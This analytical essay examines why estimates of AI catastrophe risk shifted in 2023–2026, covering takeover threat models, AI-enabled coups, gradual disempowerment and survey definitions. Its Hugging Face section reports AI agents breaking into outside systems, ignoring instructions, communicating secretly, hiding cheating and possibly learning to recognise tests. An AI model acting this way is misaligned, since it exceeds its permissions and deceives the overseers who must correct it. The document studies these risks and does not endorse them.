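Seizing power with the best AI is much harder if rivals have AI that is nearly as good, as they did in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, and the best models from xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 25 points of it. The ratings work like those in chess, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer its model's answer about 53 per cent of the time. They would prefer it 61 per cent of the time over an answer from the best model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was 79 points behind.

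The race was still close later in the year. In September, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. Both companies had released newer models by mid-November, when Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's matched Anthropic's on one index and trailed by three points on another.

Models that anyone can download have fallen slightly further behind closed ones. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best downloadable model by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and by 3.3 per cent in March 2026. The gap is small, but it has reopened after briefly closing in 2024. This is slightly discouraging for anyone who relies on freely available AI to keep powerful people in check.

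A close race is good evidence against a lead that widens gradually, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put the top companies within a few months of each other but thought the position would become extremely precarious in an intelligence explosion. Until AI does most AI research, it will be hard to tell whether one company is about to break away.

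Leaderboards also mainly cover models that companies have released. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. If such delays grow longer, one company's staff could be using much better AI than any public comparison shows.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Davidson and colleagues also worry about military AI that obeys one leader. A 2026 dispute showed what can happen when an AI company limits military use of its models. Anthropic wouldn't let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Straits Times' *US appeals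 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Two courts reached opposite results on the designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why.

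In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

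The dispute is evidence both for and against the risk of a coup. A president planning to seize power would want AI without its maker's restrictions, but so would a defence department that simply wanted dependable equipment. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic is therefore more informative than its demand. Davidson and colleagues want companies to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, and the Pentagon showed that refusing can be very expensive. But Anthropic did refuse, and one court protected it, both of which would be less likely if the checks on the president had already failed.

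The appeals court's reasoning also bears on secret loyalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A state has reason to worry about a supplier with that much influence over its systems. But if it demands models without restrictions to protect itself from a disloyal company, it also removes an obstacle to a disloyal president.

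Most of the danger may come from heads of government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forum post linking to Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. More than half of that probability involves a head of government. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. The Pentagon dispute supports that ranking, since the government took harsh action against a leading AI company within weeks of falling out with it in public. However, the post describes its figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that takes more gut estimates as input, so they don't add separate evidence.

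### Work and reliance on AI

Gradual disempowerment is difficult to test early because its first stage would look like ordinary economic progress, with people handing more tasks to AI and output growing. Stronger evidence would be a lasting fall in the share of income that goes to wages, or voters trying and failing to reverse a decision about AI.

The available figures mostly concern the first stage. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, February 2025) reported an analysis of how people used Claude. Claude worked alongside a person in 57 per cent of uses and did the task directly in 43 per cent. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the distinction was still subtle. A later Anthropic report in the same series took account of how often Claude succeeded. It found that Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design, but less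 successful at tasks that would take a person longer.

These figures come from one company's customers and don't show that anyone lost income or influence. Even a clear fall in employment would be ambiguous, because earlier machines also destroyed jobs and the workers found new ones. A forecaster who thought such a fall was one and a half times as likely if the world was heading for gradual disempowerment as if it wasn't would raise her estimate from 5 per cent to about 7.

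Anthropic's own research is a clearer case of work passing from people to AI, because the share of it that Claude leads has risen quickly. But AI researchers are among the people most able to keep their influence if they lose their jobs. A similar change among tax officials or junior army officers would be stronger evidence of gradual disempowerment, because states have so far depended on citizens for such work.

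The Pentagon dispute gives some evidence of how far a state already relies on AI. The appeals court took seriously the possibility that military operations might fail if a model shut down unexpectedly. But the Defense Department had begun removing Claude from its work earlier in the year, so its reliance on that supplier was reversible. The question that matters for this route is whether an army could give up AI altogether while its rivals kept theirs, which is much harder to answer.

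### The Hugging Face incident

The most worrying evidence for misaligned takeover, short of an actual attempt, would be AI systems that break rules to reach goals nobody gave them, hide what they are doing and carry on after developers try to train the behaviour away. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents violated instructions, communicated secretly through messageboards and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Görgen adds that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, without the company noticing.

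Paul Christiano considers the attack on Hugging Face very similar to the early part of a takeover. In lectures that Wiblin (2026) introduced that November in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argued that the attack differed from a takeover mainly in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large differences, but an incident without them could hardly be just a warning.

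*p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical, and finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. Its authors, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, still find the behaviour concerning. Their point about volition does little to weaken the case for misaligned takeover, because Carlsmith's premises require systems that plan and have faulty objectives, but not free will or consciousness.

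According to the article, other critics make a better objection, that incidents like this come from poor programming and careless security. If so, the attack would have been almost as likely in a world where alignment turns out to be easy, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that the incident combined behaviours researchers had already seen separately. Someone who knew about those behaviours should have been less surprised by the incident and should change her estimate less than someone who didn't.

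OpenAI's later experiment makes it hard to dismiss the attack as a one-off accident. The company simulated the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added decoy targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. If a forecaster thinks such an incident, together with the experimental results, is one and a half times as likely in worlds heading for misaligned takeover as in other worlds, she should raise an estimate of 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

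Astra's result should then bring her estimate down again, but probably not all the way. A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent, which would matter a great deal to a company running tens of thousands of agents. Astra might also have learned to recognise this kind of test, in which case it could get a perfect score without having become honest. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

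This bears directly on Carlsmith's hope that training would remove any power-seeking people could observe. If a forecaster raises the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, from 40 to 60 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the overall estimate rises from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent.

Carlsmith also expected serious incidents to make people act. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, then restarted a large one on 28 August under stricter requirements. If this brief response persuades the forecaster to lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowers nearly everyone, from 40 to 35 per cent, the total falls back to 6.7 per cent.

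The incident may also make a lasting human dictatorship slightly less likely. Anyone plotting one needs AI that follows orders even when nobody can supervise it properly, and OpenAI's agents did not follow their orders.

Christiano now puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In 2023 he gave takeover 22 per cent, but that figure covered every possible future, including careful ones. The two figures don't prove that his estimate rose, because they would be consistent if in 2023 he had given a reckless race a 40 per cent chance and put the risk of takeover without one at about 3 per cent (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 3.3 ≈ 22). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government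 will exist within a year. Mowshowitz also remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016.

### What came first

The dates rule out one simple explanation for the shift.

| Date | Founding texts and rankings | Events and data |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment* | |
| February 2025 | | Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude |
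| April 2025 | *AI 2027* and *AI-Enabled Coups* | |
| June 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its profile of AI-enabled power grabs | |
| February to March 2026 | | Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon |
| July 2026 | | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | | Restricted access to Astra; Anthropic's figures on automated research |

Events in 2026 can't have caused texts published in early 2025. Davidson and colleagues, who released their report on 15 April 2025, could draw on a long history of coups, rising development costs and experiments with models that hid their aims. The coups were already well known, the costs continued an existing trend, and Davidson and colleagues called the deception in those experiments basic. Kulveit and colleagues reported no experiments and published before Anthropic's usage figures came out. *AI 2027* drew on trends and war games. All these authors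 had seen several years of rapid progress in AI, which was a good reason to worry more about all these dangers but not to emphasise the newer ones over the others.

People who took up the subject later have often relied on the same arguments. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* introduced a new OpenAI team founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest long-run risk from AI. He argues, much as Drago and Laine did in 2025, that rulers may soon be able to manage without people's labour. He supports this with general history and quotations from James Madison and David Hume rather than a recent incident.

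Davidson and colleagues expected access to dangerous abilities to narrow and AI to do more of the research, and both have begun to happen. Neither is strong evidence for power concentration over misaligned takeover, because the first would probably have happened anyway and the second makes both outcomes more likely. The dispute with the Pentagon bears more directly on human power, but it gives reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate for power concentration. The attack on Hugging Face is fairly clear evidence for a higher risk of misaligned takeover. A forecaster who began 2025 with the estimates at the top of the first table, and changed them only in response to these events, should have ended 2026 with a higher total risk and a slightly smaller share of it from power concentration.

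## How much of the change comes from the definition

A forecaster's published estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe can nearly double between 2023 and 2026 even if she has barely changed her mind. This can happen if the 2023 figure covered only misaligned takeover and the 2026 figure also covers human dictatorship and gradual disempowerment. Readers therefore have to separate the effect of the broader definition from any change in her views.

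### Splitting the difference between two totals

Let *N* be the probability of the outcomes that the narrow definition covers, and *A* the additional probability from outcomes that only the wide definition includes. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later dates. If a forecaster publishes a narrow total first and a wide total later, the difference between them is

(*N*₂ + *A*₂) − *N*₁ = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) + *A*₂

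The first part, *N*₂ − *N*₁, is her change in belief under the old definition, and *A*₂ is the amount she added by counting more outcomes.

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the risk at 22 per cent in 2023, counting only misaligned takeover. In 2026 she publishes a total of 40 per cent, with 20 points for takeover and 20 for all other outcomes. The broader definition adds 20 points to her total, while her estimate for takeover, the only outcome counted in both years, falls by 2. Most readers would see the 18-point rise and conclude that she had become far more worried.

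However, the formula doesn't show when she formed the belief behind the other 20 points. Suppose she already gave those outcomes 15 per cent in 2023 but didn't report it because nobody had asked. Then 15 of the 20 points are an old belief she has only now published, and 5 are a real increase. Her wide total would have gone from 37 to 40 per cent.

| Unreported probability of other outcomes in 2023 | Wide total in 2023 | Points added by counting more outcomes | Points added by changed belief |
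|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 0 | 18 |
| 15% | 37% | 15 | 3 |
| 20% | 42% | 20 | −2 |

She publishes the same two figures, 22 and 40 per cent, in every row, but her worry has grown by 18 points in the first row and fallen in the last. The actual change depends on how many points of risk the 22 per cent left out, a number that most forecasters never published. That number also affects takeover's share of the risk. With 15 unreported points, takeover's share of her wide total fell from 59 to 50 per cent, whereas her published figures imply a fall from 100 to 50.

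Christiano's 2023 breakdown is one of the few that gives both an estimate for takeover, 22 per cent, and a wider total, 46 per cent. The wider total is close to Alexander's full total of 44 per cent from 2026. Comparing Alexander's total with Christiano's takeover estimate instead would make the risk appear to have doubled.

### One group of forecasters, several definitions

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that measured something close to the missing number (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and all were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned group.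 For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or suffered a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year. This excludes every dictatorship with a working economy. It is stricter than the narrow definition because it also excludes a misaligned takeover that leaves enough people alive and productive.

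On that question, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent by 2100, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of outcomes, which added the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in well-being. A fall counted as severe if it took the middle-ranked country below 4 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. Bolivia, the middle-ranked country at the time, scored about 5.7.

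| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, strict definition | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Adding the wider outcomes greatly reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates but widened the gap in percentage points. That gap narrowed only over the longer horizon, because the sceptics saw more risk after 2100 than the concerned group did. The sceptics gave the wider set of outcomes a 12 per cent chance in the century after 2100 and 20 per cent in the eight centuries after that, while the concerned group gave 3 and 1 per cent.

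The first two rows give a rough value for the additional probability, *A*, in 2023. Counting more outcomes added about 15 points for the concerned group and 7.5 for the sceptics, without any change in beliefs. The 7.5 points are nearly all of the sceptics' wider total. These values are rough because they come from comparing medians, and because the wider set of outcomes doesn't quite match the wide definition. The set leaves out a permanent oligarchy under which people live comfortably, and includes misery that might last only a few years.

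The survey also asked about a fall in well-being caused mainly by people using AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state. The median sceptic gave this a 4 per cent chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 2 per cent. For a similar fall that nobody intended, including one from "decentralized effects on society", the medians were 2.5 per cent for sceptics and 1 per cent for concerned participants. These estimates are the closest available to separate 2023 baselines for extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment, though they cover only cases in which well-being falls.

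Some participants changed their forecasts because of the definition. One concerned participant went from 65 to 55 per cent after giving more weight to takeovers that people initially survive. If the question had been about takeover, the estimate might not have moved. A sceptic raised a forecast partly after noticing that a collapse could count even if extinction came after 2100. The same person later cut it from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after working out that an economy that small would mean about 85 per cent of people had died. Other participants changed their beliefs about the world. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the increased attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The group's fall from 25 to 20 per cent therefore combines changes in belief with changes due to the definition.

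The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The researchers asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some participants didn't think this would necessarily be bad. If gradual disempowerment included every future in which humans stop being the main force, the typical concerned participant would presumably have put its probability by 2045 above 50 per cent.

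### What survey questions leave open

The largest surveys of AI researchers use a wider definition than Rosenberg and colleagues did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists survey rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, respondents answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each respondent saw one of three versions: whether future AI advances would cause this outcome, whether they would cause it within 100 years, or whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

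Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave the outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. A ten-point change in that share between surveys would therefore mean little unless both used the same wording. The time limit made no difference to the median answer, which IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives as 5 per cent with and without the limit (the article mistakenly calls it the mean). Most respondents may have expected any such catastrophe to come within a century, or the people who saw each version may have favoured the same round number.

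None of the versions settles whether a human dictatorship counts. If ten people rule the world permanently, nearly all humans have lost their power, but the species hasn't lost its power to something else. Two researchers with identical beliefs could therefore give different answers. A survey that asks about political outcomes separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does, is easier to interpret. Its experts gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But a country can recover from authoritarian rule, so this figure can't be added directly to an estimate of existential catastrophe.

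People who repeat estimates can make the definition even less clear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a list of experts' estimates as measuring the risk of human extinction from losing control of AI, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition of the same figures, which covers any existentially catastrophic outcome.

The latest AI Impacts survey kept the general question, so it is a better test of changed belief. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, reports that the median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The median probably exaggerates the change because respondents tend to choose round numbers. If 51 people in 100 answer 5 per cent and 49 answer 10, the median is 5, but it doubles if two people switch from 5 to 10.

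AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The increase therefore can't be a response to *Gradual Disempowerment* or the coups report, which both appeared in 2025. Respondents still disagreed widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

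*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. A survey at Harvard differed from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers in too many ways to show how much the wording contributed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' question for an audience whose average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an extra remark about "unimpeded" development, and respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

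### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Forecasters who agree on which outcomes count can still disagree about which paths to them count. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In the decisive kind, a superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects in a sudden, overwhelming event. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually call these harms ethical or social risks and discuss them separately from existential risk.

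A forecaster could miss the second kind by judging each type of damage separately. Suppose AI might cause five types of damage to society in a decade, each with an independent 30 per cent chance, and society can survive any two but not three. The chance of three or more is about 16 per cent, but a forecaster who asked only whether each could be an existential catastrophe by itself would put the total risk at zero.

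Kasirzadeh's distinction is different from the one between narrow and wide definitions. A coup can be decisive without meeting the narrow definition, and accumulating harms could meet it by ending in extinction. A forecaster who begins to consider accumulative paths to extinction will therefore raise her estimate under the old definition. The formula will correctly count this as a change in belief, but she may have changed her estimate because she noticed an omission rather than because of any event.

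Kasirzadeh cites Ord as a supporter of the decisive view because *The Precipice* treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Ord's definition also includes dystopias that nobody wanted, which sound much more gradual. The two descriptions are consistent if the decisive event is the moment when a decline becomes irreversible, which people might recognise only years later. Ord called this moment "the point where we failed", and gradual disempowerment could reach it without anything dramatic happening.

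### AI rule behind a human figurehead

Suppose a president signs every decree, but AI systems decide what the decrees contain. A forecaster would call this extreme power concentration if she goes by who holds office, but AI rule if she goes by who makes the decisions.

A useful test is whether the AI systems carry out the president's orders when those orders conflict with their goals. If they do, he is in charge, however much he normally delegates. If they reliably delay such orders, talk him out of them or ignore them, he is a figurehead, and his regime isn't extreme power concentration, which requires a small group of humans to make all the important decisions. It is a misaligned takeover if the AI systems arranged it to gain control, and gradual disempowerment if people handed over one decision after another without any coordinated seizure.

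The test is less helpful if the AI systems have shaped what the president wants, so that he never disagrees with them. Outsiders also might not know which of his orders the systems had ignored. Two forecasters could expect the same events and classify them differently, which would change how the risk is divided between categories but not the total.

A forecaster who counts the same outcome under both headings and then adds them will get a total that is too high. Suppose the invented forecaster reached 40 per cent in 2026 by adding 20 for misaligned takeover, 12 for extreme power concentration and 8 for gradual disempowerment. If she counted 5 points for figurehead regimes under both takeover and power concentration, her total without the double counting is 35. Once the 15 points she left unreported in 2023 are included, her wide total has fallen from 37 to 35 per cent, while her published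 figure has risen from 22 to 40.

Real surveys produce overlaps of this kind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These add up to at least 180 per cent, which can't be a probability. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85 per cent if they were independent (1 − 0.9^18) and 10 per cent if they always happened together. The study had rules for sorting harms, but acknowledged that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in two categories. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by defining their outcomes so that only one could happen.

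### Arguments, neglect, optimism and audience

A better argument can change a forecaster's mind without a new event or definition, but the effect may be small among people who already have firm opinions. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, eight weeks of discussion moved the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 percentage points. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and said demonstrations of dangerous AI would affect them more. But one sceptic raised their estimate from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, partly because of thinking about a period in which AI systems increasingly control people but are not yet completely superior.

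Participants gave weight to other people's opinions as well as their arguments. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most of the others had given higher ones. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. If forecasters generally behave like this, a few influential texts could shift many estimates, and the new estimates would not all be independent evidence.

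Neglectedness helps explain why 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration so highly despite its "high uncertainty around the scope of the issue". It can also explain why a researcher would write about coups instead of adding to the much larger literature on misalignment.

Greater optimism about alignment would lower the estimate for misaligned takeover and so increase the share of everything else. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 found no such increase in optimism among specialists. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes people who predicted catastrophe as apparently losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment*, the coups report and *AI 2027* all appeared during that period, so the timing seems to fit, but losing a public argument does not mean that specialists became more hopeful. Davidson assumes that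 developers have solved alignment when he estimates gradual disempowerment, but he does not necessarily expect them to solve it.

Optimism explains even less of the change after the Hugging Face attack. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Alexander fits the optimistic explanation better, since his 20 per cent estimate for misalignment depends on AI helping to solve the problem.

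Writers may also choose the danger that will persuade their readers. Davidson thought the threat of coups might persuade people who weren't convinced by misalignment, and one commenter on his post expected governments to accept the idea easily. That is a reason to publicise coups even if their probability hasn't changed. It doesn't suggest that Davidson was exaggerating, since he could sincerely worry about both dangers. But the number of articles about coups is a poor guide to how likely their writers think a coup is.

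Public debate moved back toward misalignment in the summer of 2026. This doesn't show whether the earlier shift was mainly due to audience or to evidence, because in either case attention should have returned to misalignment once the evidence for it became more persuasive.

### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | What changed | Explanation that fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | An old worry gained a name and a fuller case | More detailed argument | The paper has no experiments and no probability |
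| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Coups received much more attention | More detailed argument, neglectedness and audience | Davidson gave the last two as reasons himself |
| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* | Later summaries called the slowdown ending "oligarchy" | A wider idea of what counts as failure | The story was the same, and Kokotajlo still ranked loss of control first |
| 80,000 Hours' list | Power concentration rose to second place | Neglectedness and reorganised categories | Misaligned takeover stayed first |
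| Christiano, 2023 and 2026 | His takeover figure went from 22% to about 50% | Different conditions, possibly with new evidence | The later figure assumes that people build AI as fast as they can |
| Alexander, 2026 | He gave 20% as his headline figure, but his wide total is 44% | Definition | He gave no earlier figure for the other outcomes |
| AI Impacts surveys, 2023 and 2024 | The median rose from 5% to 10% | Changed belief | The general question stayed the same |
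| A participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues | The estimate fell from 65% to 55% | Definition | Takeovers that people survived didn't count |

The AI Impacts surveys are the clearest case of a change in belief, though the second sample may have included different kinds of researcher from the first. The survey question combines every route to extinction or severe disempowerment, so the increase in probability could have come entirely from misaligned takeover.
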